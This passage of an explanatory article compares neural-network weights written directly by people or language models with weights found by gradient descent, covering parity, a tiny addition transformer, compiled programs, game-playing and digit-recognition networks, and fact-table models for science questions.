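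Other simplifications in the calculation favour training. A designer can set many weights with one decision. For example, an instruction to set a million of them to zero takes only a few tokens. The estimate for training also leaves out failed runs and the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, but this doesn't change the result if the designer and the network use the same fraction. The calculation also leaves out the compute used to train the designer, which is reasonable if the designer has many other uses.

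The comparison is very different for small networks. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra had written a network of 20,486 weights that plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They compared it with a network of the same design that had trained for 500 million steps of play. Training on one step takes about 6 × 20,486, or 123,000, operations, so training on every step once takes about 60 trillion. If the designer uses, say, 100 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight, it can produce only about 300 tokens of thought with the same number of operations.

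In practice, the training method uses each step several times, and running the game also takes compute, so the budget might be a few thousand tokens. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, counted 815 non-zero weights in Astra's network. Listing those weights with their positions would probably take a few thousand tokens, not counting any reasoning. Training therefore probably took less compute, but the trained network played much worse, possibly because of poor tuning.

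Goworek and colleagues suggest that running a frontier model to write weights could well take more compute than training them, and that this would probably also undermine hopes of self-improvement through weight editing. The claim is plausible for networks as small as theirs, where 500 million training steps are very few compared with the frontier model's 100 billion weights. It is less convincing for a network like V4-Pro, which has a far larger training set.

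For the largest networks, the computation required doesn't by itself rule out writing the weights, but it does rule out imitating gradient descent by reasoning. If working out one gradient entry took a single token, the gradient for one token of training data would take N tokens, and the designer would run out of tokens after 60 such gradients. Training computes 20N of them, one for each token of its data. To compete, a designer would need to know something that makes most of those gradients unnecessary, such as a rule that sets many weights at once. We can't learn whether such rules exist for a language model by counting operations.

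### Parity, where gradients carry almost no signal

For some tasks, a designer has such a rule and gradient descent makes no progress. The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. In a harder version of the task of computing it, only the bits in certain positions count, and the learner doesn't know which. If positions 2, 3 and 5 count, the string 01101 is odd, because it has a 1 in all three.

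In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah picked a random subset of positions in a string of bits and trained a network with one hidden layer to predict whether the number of 1s in those positions was odd or even. Longer strings made the task harder, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable amount of training, even though it was large enough to represent the correct function.

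Parity is hard for gradient descent to learn because accuracy doesn't improve gradually as a guess gets closer to the right subset. A guess that leaves out just one of the right positions is correct exactly half the time, since the missing bit is 1 in half of all strings and then reverses the answer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, at any setting of the weights, the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the right one. With d bits, its variance across the possible subsets is at most C/2^d, where C depends on the network and its current weights. For 30 bits, 2^d is already about a billion. The Alignment Forum post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* compares this to hunting for treasure with a box that answers "warmer" or "colder", truthfully with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and otherwise at random.

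A designer who knows the subset can write the weights in a few minutes. Give each hidden neuron an input weight of 1 for the positions that count and 0 for the others, so that its weighted sum is s, the number of 1s that count. Let the neurons subtract 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on from s, and replace any negative result with 0. Then combine them with output weights of 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on, alternating from there. With four positions that count, this gives:

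| s | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 for odd and 0 for even. For strings of 30 bits, it needs at most 30 hidden neurons, or 960 weights in total, and one rule sets all the weights. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a similar construction with somewhat more neurons.

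This comparison is unfair to gradient descent, since the designer was told the subset. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that the difficulty comes from choosing the subset at random and hiding it, and that a suitable network can learn the parity of all the bits. But a designer can also find a hidden subset from examples. The designer can assign each position an unknown that is 1 if the position counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then an equation in these unknowns in which only odd and even matter.

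With three-bit strings, if 010 is odd, position 2 counts. If 110 is also odd, position 1 doesn't count, because adding its bit changed nothing. If 011 is even, position 3 counts. The Alignment Forum post explains that for n bits, about 2n random examples are nearly always enough, and solving the resulting equations takes on the order of n³ steps. For 30 bits, that means 60 examples and tens of thousands of steps. Weights set this way are not purely written, because the designer fitted the subset to data, though without using gradient descent. The method needs correct labels, because a single wrong one can spoil the solution.

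Gasnikov and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the work of Yurii Nesterov, who won the 2026 Gauss Prize for applied mathematics. By the mid-1980s, mathematicians knew the minimum number of queries needed to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function using only its value and gradient at chosen points, and they had methods that reached this limit. The interior-point methods that Nesterov developed with Arkadi Nemirovski generally did better because they also use the function's internal structure, so the limit doesn't apply to them. A neural network's error is not bowl-shaped, so these theorems don't carry over to training, but solving equations beats gradient descent on parity for a similar reason.

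Understanding a task can also help gradient descent without replacing it. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small pictures, each showing a sloping line, and trained it to say whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. Training only on the final answer was slow, and with enough pictures in each example it made no progress. Training on the slope of each line as well was much faster, because it split the task into parts that gradient descent could learn.

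*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent can even learn hidden parities in a reasonable number of steps if each step uses few enough examples and the starting weights are chosen carefully. Somebody has to design those weights, but they can do so without knowing the subset. This result contradicts the Alignment Forum post's claim that no choice of starting weights or batch size would help. The 2017 proof concerns gradients averaged over all possible strings, so it doesn't rule out a method that uses the details of individual examples.

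### Training that carries out someone else's algorithm

Welper (2020) proves in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* that for any algorithm that computes good weights for a network from labelled examples, one can build a larger network, containing the original, in which gradient descent arrives at exactly those weights. Gradient descent needs only one more step than the algorithm.

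Welper describes the algorithm as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. The extra part of the network represents each state of the machine as a corner of a geometric figure. Welper shapes the error around each corner so that the next step of gradient descent leads to the corner for the machine's next state. The training goes like this:

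1. The first step copies the labels into some of the weights and switches the output from the original network to the extra part.
2. Each further step carries out one step of the algorithm.
3. When the algorithm has finished, the last step switches the output back to the original network, which now uses the weights that the algorithm computed.

The extension has fewer than 12 extra layers, whose width grows in proportion to the number of labels and the memory the algorithm uses. In this version, the error sometimes rises during training. Preventing any rise would require layers wide enough to encode every possible state of the machine, which Welper considers infeasible.

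The theorem seems at first to settle the matter in favour of training, since gradient descent can find anything a designer's method can find. For parity, the designer's algorithm could solve the equations for the hidden subset and then fill in the weights from the rule above, and gradient descent on the extended network would produce those same weights. This doesn't conflict with the 2017 proof, because the extended network has room for every individual label and is trained with exact gradients.

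But whoever builds the extension must already have the algorithm and build its table of rules into the network by hand, so gradient descent doesn't discover anything here. No gradients pass through the original network. Gradient descent only moves the machine from one state to the next, which any computer could do without it. Welper says the construction is handcrafted and not meant for practical use, and presents it as an idealized picture of what methods that search for good architectures or starting weights might produce. If such a search found the extension for parity by itself, that would be a real success for search. But the theorem proves only that the extension exists, not that a search would find it in a reasonable time.

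The theorem counts against the premise that people who design weights build in knowledge while people who train them use a general method. Someone who trains Welper's network for parity has built in just as much knowledge as someone who solves the equations and writes the 960 weights directly.

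## How do written weights compare with trained ones when the task is a known algorithm?

Addition is a good first test of written weights against trained ones because a designer can state the whole procedure for it. One such test is AdderBoard, a contest that began in early 2026 to build the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers.

A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which here are digits and signs, and keeps a short list of numbers for each position. In a step called attention, each position receives a weighted average of the numbers at earlier positions. A small ordinary network then processes each position separately. Finally, the transformer scores every possible next token. The surrounding program adds the highest-scoring token to the sequence and runs the transformer again, so the answer appears one digit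 at a time.

### The smallest network that can add

The machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos started the contest after asking two coding agents to train the smallest adder they could. Anthropic's Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644. Other people soon made far smaller ones.

An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums exactly right. It must use attention and produce its answer digit by digit, and the code that runs it must contain nothing specific to addition. In one of the two categories, the designer works out the weights, and in the other, the weights must come from a training method general enough to use on other problems. Entries are ranked by number of parameters, and a value that appears in several places in the network counts only once.

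In April 2026, the smallest written network on the list had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. Both got every test sum right. Outside the list, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters that also made no mistakes. The code file *TinyAdder* contains a written network with 9, although its author admits to pushing the rules.

### One written solution, step by step

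*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, by an entrant listed as alexlitz, explains a network with 36 written parameters. The network builds up the entire sum as one number and then reads off its digits from the left, whereas people usually add column by column and carry a 1 whenever a column goes over 9.

The network first has to line up the digits by place value. The input has a fixed layout, with each number padded to ten digits with leading zeros, so a digit's distance from the last plus or equals sign determines its place value. The network gets place values from ALiBi, a standard variant of attention that subtracts a fixed amount from a position's score for every step of distance. Attention weights are exponentials of these scores. If the fixed amount is the natural logarithm of 10, each further step divides the weight by 10, which gives a billion for the first digit,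 a hundred million for the second and so on down to 1. Ordinary attention would spoil this pattern because it makes the weights add up to 1, so the design uses a variant that lets them add up to less.

The first layer then multiplies each digit by its place value, and the second layer combines the products. Attention can only average, so the second layer outputs the total divided by roughly the number of tokens so far. The network divides everything it compares with the total in the same way, so the division doesn't affect the result.

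There is no separate step for carrying. In 47 + 85, the digits contribute 40, 7, 80 and 5, which add up to 132. The extra ten from 7 + 5 is already in the total.

To write the answer, the network treats the digits it has already produced as negative, so the total shrinks to what is left to write. For each candidate digit d, it computes the distance between this remainder and (d + 0.5) times the current place value, and it chooses the digit with the smallest distance. For 132, this goes as follows:

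| Place value | Left to write | Distances for the closest candidates | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 132 | 82 for 0, 18 for 1, 118 for 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 7 for 2, 3 for 3, 13 for 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 for 1, 0.5 for 2 | 2 |

Adding 0.5 makes the network pick the largest digit that still fits into the remainder. At the last digit, nothing is left over, so two candidates tie and the design has to round up.

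The total can have 11 digits, and the usual 32-bit number format is accurate to only about 7, so the network uses 64-bit numbers.

### Why the written adders are smaller

Papailiopoulos's explanation is that a written network doesn't have to be one that gradient descent can find. For example, the designer of the 36-parameter network doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn it, partly because its output scores are large enough to make training unstable, and partly because almost nobody trains with 64-bit numbers. The designer also recognizes that the task is a special case: "I can hand code this one but not the one for writing poetry."

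According to Zarechnev's account, training the 57-parameter network required twelve rounds of changes to somebody else's 242-parameter design. After each round, Zarechnev worked with Claude to look for waste in the trained weights. For instance, one matrix had a row of numbers close to zero, so the next version left that row out. The final network trains in about five minutes on one graphics chip. For most of that time it gets almost no complete sums right, and then its accuracy rises suddenly.

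The choice of training examples made a large difference. In a sum like 9,999,999,999 + 1, the carry runs through every column, but such sums almost never come up at random. Only about one in ten training runs of a 75-parameter version succeeded when a modest share of the examples involved carrying. All three runs of a 74-parameter version succeeded when that share started much higher and gradually fell.

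The trained adders also contain a lot of human and AI understanding of addition. In Zarechnev's network, the ten digits must be evenly spaced on a circle, which takes 3 parameters instead of the 20 needed to place them freely. The codes for each digit's position in the sequence are fixed in advance, so they don't count as parameters. Gradient descent found the 57 parameters, but only within a structure that people and Claude had fitted closely to the task.

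How far written weights lead depends on which numbers count as parameters. The 36-parameter network has 95 nonzero weights. Its author reaches 36 by leaving out weights that only copy a number from one place to another, and estimates that small redesigns and more generous rules could reduce the count to about 12. AdderBoard's rules allow constants that belong to the architecture to be left out of the count, though the author concedes that the factor in ALiBi should arguably be included. A parallel contest with stricter rules counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers as well as trainable parameters, according to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*.

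Zarechnev compares the trained network's 57 parameters with the 36 to 40 in written networks, and estimates that having to learn the solution makes a network about 1.4 times as large. Compared with AdderBoard's record of 10, the trained network is nearly 6 times as large. In both comparisons, the written adder is smaller and just as accurate, so the bitter-lesson argument would be false if it covered every network. But few people need a smaller adder, since ordinary code adds numbers perfectly without a network.

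### Programs that compile into weights

Goedecke points out that people already knew how to express any simple program as a neural network. Some had automated the work. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do, and Tracr, a compiler from 2023, translates RASP programs into weights.

Suppose a program should report, at each position in a string of digits, what share of the digits so far are 7s. This takes two operations. The first marks every 7 with a 1 and every other digit with a 0, and the second averages the marks up to the current position. For the string 7277, the results are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75.

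Tracr turns the marking into a small feedforward network that gives a fixed answer for each possible digit. It turns the averaging into attention that gives equal weight to every position so far. Each position's list of numbers has separate places for the digits, the marks and the averages, so operations don't overwrite each other's results. Tracr orders the layers so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on. ALTA, a later compiler from 2024, also allows loops, which it runs by passing the data through the same layer repeatedly.

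Compiled programs can be large. In *nesformer*, the programmer dbreunig compiled the processor of the NES, Nintendo's 1980s games console, into the weights of an unmodified version of the language model Qwen3.5.

Compiling a known algorithm into weights needs no training data or gradient descent, and if the program is right, the weights are too. But the program has to exist first, and it can normally run with less compute as ordinary code. One reason to want it as weights is to combine it with a trained network, so that the trained weights handle language and the written ones handle arithmetic, for example. *Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes AI agents that write small modules, such as a calculator, and attach them to a finished language model, where they stay off until needed. With such modules attached, a small Qwen model reached 80% on a set of school maths problems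 after reinforcement learning, against 68% for reinforcement learning alone.

### A Breakout player in a single reply

Compilers follow fixed rules, and the people who wrote adders by hand could run them and fix the bugs. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), by the MIT team behind the Breakout network, reported that GPT-6 Astra could write working networks without a compiler or any testing.

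The test used three games from MinAtar, a set of Atari games simplified to fit a small grid. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom to keep a ball in play and break bricks. Astra received a description of each game and its source code. In one reply, without running any code, it then had to give all 20,486 weights of a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

The opponent was a network of the same design that learned by playing. It trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that uses gradient descent to make moves more likely if they turned out better than expected. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) gives the MIT scores, averaged over 1,000 games. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, then repeated the weight-writing experiment.

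| Game | Written by Astra, MIT | Trained for 500 million steps, MIT | Written by Astra, Turing Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 | 514, 550 and 307 in three runs |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 | 66 on average |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 | 26 |

Takehi and colleagues wrote in their summary that Astra's networks outplay networks trained for 100 million steps. Honnibal (2026) notes in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that after 500 million steps, those networks lost only at Breakout. The trained networks were slightly ahead at Asterix and well ahead at Seaquest.

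Astra could have reproduced a Breakout network from its training data. To check, Goworek and colleagues asked it for networks for two versions of the game that they had made, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. The network for the normal game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these. The networks that Astra wrote for the new versions averaged 515 on both, so it was evidently working from the source code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote two networks for the swapped game that scored about 450. But at the MIT experiment's reasoning setting, it often reached its output limit before writing any weights.

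### A program in disguise

The first layer of Astra's Breakout network computes where the ball will land, and the second moves the paddle there. The ball travels one cell diagonally at each step, so a ball in column 3 that is moving right and has four rows to fall will land in column 7, unless it hits a wall first.

One neuron can do this sum for balls moving right. The network's input has one number for each cell, 1 if the ball is there and 0 if it isn't. If the weight for each cell is its column plus the number of rows left to fall, the weighted sum is the landing column, because only the ball's cell contributes. Handling bounces and balls moving left takes a few more neurons. Astra used 6 of the 32 in the first layer, two for the ball's direction and four for the landing column.

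This is why only 815 of the network's weights are nonzero. Many of these are very large, up to 1,000, so that neurons in the second layer switch fully on or off. In a trained network of the same design, nearly every weight is in use, and half have a magnitude below about 0.08.

Goworek and colleagues tested this explanation by having Astra and Opus 5.5 separately translate the finished network back into Python. They had the weights, the rules and the game's source code, but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and had the same average score as the network over 1,000 games, 502.9. The translations also showed that no part of the network responds to the bricks. The network only keeps the ball in play, and the bricks break as a result.

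Maier had criticized the MIT work for leaving out an obvious comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues made that comparison by giving several models the same prompt but asking for a Python program instead of weights.

| Model | Game | Score of its program | Score of its networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Breakout | 580 | about 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Asterix | 301 | about 15 |
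| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Breakout | 439 | 19 to 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Breakout | 129 on average | below 5 on average |

Every model's programs did better than its networks. Astra's networks, the best of them, scored half to two-thirds as much as its programs. Many of the program results come from a single run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but most of the differences are too large for that to matter much.

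The July models could already write good programs for these games, but they couldn't put those programs into weights. Two months later Astra could, with some loss. If models keep improving at this step, the loss may disappear, but an exact copy of a program only plays as well as the program does. For a task like Breakout, a designer with a good strategy therefore gains nothing by writing it as weights, unless it has to be part of a network. The method also depends on having a strategy to translate, and Astra did much worse at recognizing handwritten digits, for which nobody can write down the rules.

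### How good was the trained opponent?

There are good reasons to doubt the most striking number in the MIT results, the trained Breakout network's score of 25. Goworek and colleagues took this score from the MIT post without retraining the network, and they think the training was probably poorly tuned. A 2024 study by Kong and colleagues reports an average of 679 for carefully tuned PPO on the same game, which is higher than any of Astra's networks scored. The two studies may have used different set-ups and scoring methods, so 679 and 517 are not directly comparable.

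Astra's own network has the same design as the trained one and scores over 500, which shows that 20,486 weights are enough to play well. The trained network's size therefore can't explain its low score. The problem was in the training, and if other researchers can score several hundred points with PPO, the most likely cause is this particular training run rather than gradient descent in general.

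Astra could also read the source code, which specifies exactly how the ball moves, while PPO had to learn this by playing. As with parity, this makes the comparison unfair to gradient descent. But in practice a designer often does have the rules, and an approach that can't use them is at a disadvantage.

The Breakout result is therefore good evidence that a language model can write a strong network for a simple game without any practice, but poor evidence that written networks are better than trained ones. In the MIT results for Asterix and Seaquest, even these probably weak trained networks matched or beat the written ones.

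### Go with and without test runs

Go is a harder test because no short strategy plays it well. Takehi and colleagues had Astra write a network of 1.5 million weights to play Go on a small 9×9 board. This time Astra could use Python to fill in the weights. In one version of the test, Astra could not run the network. In another, Astra could test it with up to 50 forward passes.

Maier describes the knowledge that Astra built in. The network tracks liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones, because a group with none is captured. It also detects groups with one liberty left, and eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group safe.

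The strongest opponent was a network of the same size, trained with PPO on 20.5 million games. The other two were smaller trained networks.

| Opponent | Games won with no forward passes | Games won with 50 forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Two small trained networks | 54 to 55% | 81 to 84% |
| Trained network of the same size | 26 to 43% | 70 to 79% |

*Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026) describes how Astra improved its network by having it play practice games, studying its losses and editing the weights to correct the faults. Without this testing, the network lost most of its games against an equally large opponent. With 50 passes of testing and editing, it won most of them.

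Part of the gain could come from catching plain errors, as a programmer does by running the code. But Go also requires judgements that no rule settles, such as whether to capture two stones now or make a larger group safe. A designer can know that both matter without knowing how much weight to give each, and playing games is a good way to find out. Breakout required little such judgement, since a network that always meets the ball can hardly do badly. Testing would still have helped there, because Astra's three Breakout networks came from the same prompt but scored between 307 and 550. A few trial games would have been enough to pick the best.

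With feedback, Astra was searching as well as reasoning. The best Go network came from reasoning about the results of a small number of trials, so it does not fit neatly into the bitter-lesson argument's contrast between reasoning and training.

The number of trials was small. One forward pass can process many board positions in parallel, so 50 passes may have covered a lot of play, but almost certainly far less than 20.5 million games. Understanding seems to have let Astra learn much more from each game than gradient descent did. But Maier notes that there was only one written network for each allowance of forward passes, so luck may explain some of the difference. The opponents were also the MIT team's own networks rather than established Go programs, and the Breakout result makes it unsafe to assume that they were trained well.

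A later experiment used tasks with exact procedures and gave the model even less feedback. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *不用训练！Opus 5.5直接手写Transformer权重，13类任务全拿100%* (2026) that researchers at Microsoft and three American universities had Opus 5.5 write transformers for 13 kinds of algorithmic task. Opus wrote Python code that set the weights, received a single score for the result, and revised the code, repeating this for about 39 rounds on average. In all 26 runs, the final network got every answer right on a hidden test.

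If each score had three digits, it could hold at most about 10 bits, so 39 scores would hold fewer than 400 bits, enough to specify about 24 weights at 16 bits each. Nearly everything else in the networks must have come from the task descriptions and from what Opus already knew. Weaker models also succeeded but needed more weights. The median network had about 100,000 weights for Anthropic's smaller model, Haiku 5.5, and 41,600 for the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5. Opus's networks were smaller still.

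## How far do written weights get when nobody can state the program?

People recognize handwritten digits easily but can't say exactly how. One description of a 7 is a horizontal bar with a stroke slanting down from its right end. But some people add a second bar across the middle or bend the slanting stroke, and a 1 with a long flag at the top also fits the description. The rules for addition cover every sum, whereas any rule for recognizing a 7 has exceptions that nobody can fully list.

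The form of the input makes this harder. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is 28 by 28 pixels, so a network receives 784 brightness values rather than strokes or bars. Moving a digit three pixels to the left changes most of the values along its outline, even though the digit is the same.

### Digits in a single reply

As with the games, Goworek and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for an MNIST network in one reply and without tools. They showed it none of the images. The network again had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, with one output per digit and about 26,500 weights in all.

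Astra's three networks got 55.7%, 47.2% and 46.0% of the 10,000 test images right, an average of 49.6%. Guessing would get about 10%. In all three, the first layer detects strokes, bars, the insides of loops, and ink in certain regions, and the second compares these features with several hand-drawn variants of each digit. The networks recognized 74 to 86% of the 0s and 1s but only 17 to 23% of the 9s.

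As with Breakout, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for networks for an altered version of the task, with the digits rotated by a quarter turn. These networks averaged 49.4% accuracy on rotated digits and only 18 to 22% on upright ones, while a network written for upright digits got 12% on rotated ones. So Astra wasn't reproducing a memorized network here either.

A network of the same shape, trained on 60,000 images, reached 96.7% accuracy. A much simpler method reached 82.0%. It averages all the training images of each digit, then assigns a new image to the digit whose average it most resembles.

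The simple method needs data but no gradient descent, and its result would fit easily into Astra's network. If x is the image and m the average image for some digit, the squared difference between them is smallest for the digit with the highest value of

m · x − ½ (m · m)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists pixel by pixel and adding up the products. This is a weighted sum plus a constant, which a single neuron can compute, so ten neurons are enough for all ten digits. Astra had room for these weights but didn't know the averages. Simple averaging closes 32 of the 47 percentage points between the written networks and the trained one, so most of Astra's shortfall on this task came from not having the data. The last 15 points required a better way of using it.

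### Fifty rounds of feedback

Toumbourou gave the designer, Claude Fable 5.2, some access to the data. Claude wrote code that set all 5,994 weights of a small convolutional network. The network slides eight filters over the image, combines their results with sixteen more filters and then computes a score for each digit. The code could build filters and templates from formulas or strokes, but the rules forbade fitting, regression and search.

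Claude had 50 attempts. After each one, it received the network's error and accuracy on 10,000 training images and a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network mistook each digit for each of the others. In one case, the matrix from the first attempt showed that the network had misclassified 271 of the 2s as 8s and 266 of the 6s as 4s. Claude never saw the test images or the network's score on them.

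The final networks of the three runs scored 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% on the test images, and all three were still improving when the attempts ran out. In the best run, the first network scored 71%. Accuracy reached 83% by the 18th attempt, after Claude added corner detectors. Claude then spent about a dozen attempts mostly measuring strokes, and at the 31st attempt rebuilt the final layer from those measurements, which raised accuracy to 89%. Fine adjustments brought it to 91.3%.

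Toumbourou compares this to computer vision in the 1990s, when engineers designed the features a program should look for by hand and trained only the last stage. In the 1998 paper that introduced MNIST, Yann LeCun and colleagues called designing such features "a daunting task which, unfortunately, must be redone for each new problem". Claude used many of the same techniques, including line detectors at four angles, detectors for holes or the ends of strokes, and templates of whole digits.

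It also used log-odds scoring, an old statistical method for combining weak clues. Suppose that 90% of 9s have a loop near the top but only 10% of other digits do. A loop there then adds ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the score for 9, and the network adds up such amounts for all the features it finds. This method needs good estimates of the percentages, which explains why Claude used 22 to 27 of its 50 attempts for measurement. A designer can get these estimates by submitting a network whose answer depends only on whether a certain feature is present. The confusion matrix then shows how often each digit has that feature.

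The rules barred the code from fitting the network to the data, but Claude was in effect doing so itself from one attempt to the next. One confusion matrix can hold about 700 bits, so 50 of them could hold nearly 6 bits for every weight in the network. The single scores that Opus 5.5 received on the algorithmic tasks held far less information. Claude also had advantages over Astra's single reply besides feedback. It had a convolutional network, which suits images better, and its first attempt in the best run already did 21 points better than Astra's average.

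Toumbourou notes that ordinary training with Adam, a common version of gradient descent, reaches about the same accuracy after 50 steps. For a network this small, 50 steps take a computer seconds at most, and training would normally continue for many more steps. For each of its 50 steps, Claude, a frontier model, had to study the results and write a new program.

### A curve detector rebuilt by hand

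Some parts of vision have turned out to be easier to write down, at least after training had found them. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) examines ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, that each respond to curves in a different orientation. The researchers worked out from the weights how earlier layers combine small edges into lines and lines into curves. One of them then built a replacement for the circuit without copying the trained weights.

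The replacement has around 50,000 weights, but a few rules set them all. For example, an arch detector gets positive weights from detectors for a rising line on the left, a level line at the top and a falling line on the right. Rotating this arrangement gives the detectors for the other orientations, so the designer only has to understand one. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes the result as hundreds of neurons over five layers, with weights filled in by a small Python program.

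Cammarata and colleagues tested the written neurons on artificial images of curves. Across a range of radii and orientations, the written neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did. The test measured agreement on clean drawings, not accuracy in recognizing objects. On real images, which vary in colour and texture, the written neurons were less robust than the trained ones.

The experiment shows that people can understand part of a trained vision network well enough to write it again. But they had the trained network to learn from, and detecting curves is an early step in recognizing an object. At the time, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, with far better coverage in the early layers than in the rest.

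The team had not seen all the structure in the curve neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) finds that InceptionV1 represents a curve's orientation as one continuous quantity, which the individual neurons capture only coarsely, with gaps between them. Some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve upside down, which the paper explains as a second pattern within the same representation. A designer who copied the neurons one by one would miss this structure.

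*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which included the 13 algorithmic tasks, also found a similar boundary between early and later vision in the brain. The researchers had Gemini 4 Carbon write a program that computes features of photographs. Over 600 rounds of feedback, the program grew to 14 kinds of computation, such as measuring edges, colour contrast and the curvature of outlines. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts people's brain activity from these features.

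On a separate set of brain scans, the written features predicted activity in early visual areas about as well as features from AlexNet, a trained network from 2012. In later areas, which respond to things like faces and places, the correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.317 for the written features and 0.391 for AlexNet. Mehta and colleagues think the written features probably do worse there because they lack depth. Their written programs run many short computations side by side, while a trained network builds each layer's features from the previous layer's. They call writing such deep hierarchies without gradient descent an open problem.

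### Pixels have no names, but words do

Photographs are much harder than digits to classify with written weights. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Across eight network designs, accuracy was between 21% and 28%, compared with 10% for guessing. Training the same designs on 45,000 labelled photographs gave accuracies of 49% to 71%.

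Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because Opus's networks did no better in a version where it saw 192 example photographs of each kind. It wasn't allowed to process them with code, so unlike Claude in the digit experiment, it had no measurements to work from. A designer can't work out what number to put at a particular position in a filter just by looking at a picture of a frog.

In another version, the input came from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network that sorted each patch of a photograph into one of 256 types. Opus looked at five unlabelled photographs containing each type, named the objects in them and used the tallies to fill in a table of 2,570 weights. This reached 96.1%. Gradient descent did about as well on the same input with only 100 labels, so the result was mostly due to DINOv2, whose own weights were trained. But Opus could write the last stage because it could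 now state what each weight meant, such as how strongly a certain type of patch suggests a frog.

Ok and Lee also had Opus write networks that sort news articles into four topics. Opus saw the names of the topics and a list of the 2,000 most frequent words, but no articles. Its simplest network has one weight for each pair of word and topic, and for each topic it adds up the weights of the words in an article. Because words already have meanings, a designer who has never seen the articles can still guess that "coach" should count towards sport.

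This network got 84.5% of articles right. Training the same design from a random start would take about 4,200 labelled articles to match that, and more complex designs would take up to 9,200. With only 100 labelled articles, training reached 63.6% from a random start and 84.7% from the written weights. With 10,000, it reached 86.6% from a random start and 86.8% from the written weights. Opus's knowledge of words therefore took the place of thousands of labelled articles, but it added little once training had enough of them.

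Word lists work less well when meaning depends on how words combine. Mehta and colleagues gave Opus four language tasks, and this time let it revise its transformers after seeing their scores. On three of the tasks, including judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, the transformers scored well above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. On the fourth, deciding whether two sentences say the same thing, they scored below that baseline.

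The best network for telling positive sentences from negative ones recognizes 1,515 word patterns that Opus wrote out. A second stage checks for a word such as "not" before each positive pattern and, if it finds one, counts the pattern as negative. A final stage adds up the results. The network handles "not a good film" but would have trouble with irony, or with a sentence that praises the actors in order to criticize the plot.

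These language networks still look like programs. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports that in 21 of the 24 networks Mehta and colleagues released, 99% of the weights are exactly zero, and 95% of the nonzero weights are small whole numbers or powers of two. When nobody knew a complete procedure, the language model made up an approximate one and wrote it into the weights, much as Astra had done with its Breakout strategy.

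### Science questions and a table of facts

Ok and Lee's main experiment used 3,530 school science questions from a test collection called ARC. Each has four possible answers, so guessing gets 25%. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights. Each model saw ten questions with their answers and could test its weights on questions it made up.

In one part of the experiment, the writers had to fill in the weights of 15 published architectures, mostly transformers, starting from random values. In another, they could design the model themselves. All three writers chose the same basic design, a table of facts with a fixed lookup procedure, and none used attention or the dense layers of an ordinary network.

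Opus's first table has 4,288 rows, each made from a short sentence that Opus wrote. A word list maps related forms such as "bird", "birds" and "bird's" to one concept, and a typical row contains about seven concepts. Rarer concepts have larger weights, about 7 for one that occurs in 4 facts and about 2.5 for one that occurs in 400.

To judge a possible answer, the model compares it with every fact. In simplified form, the score is

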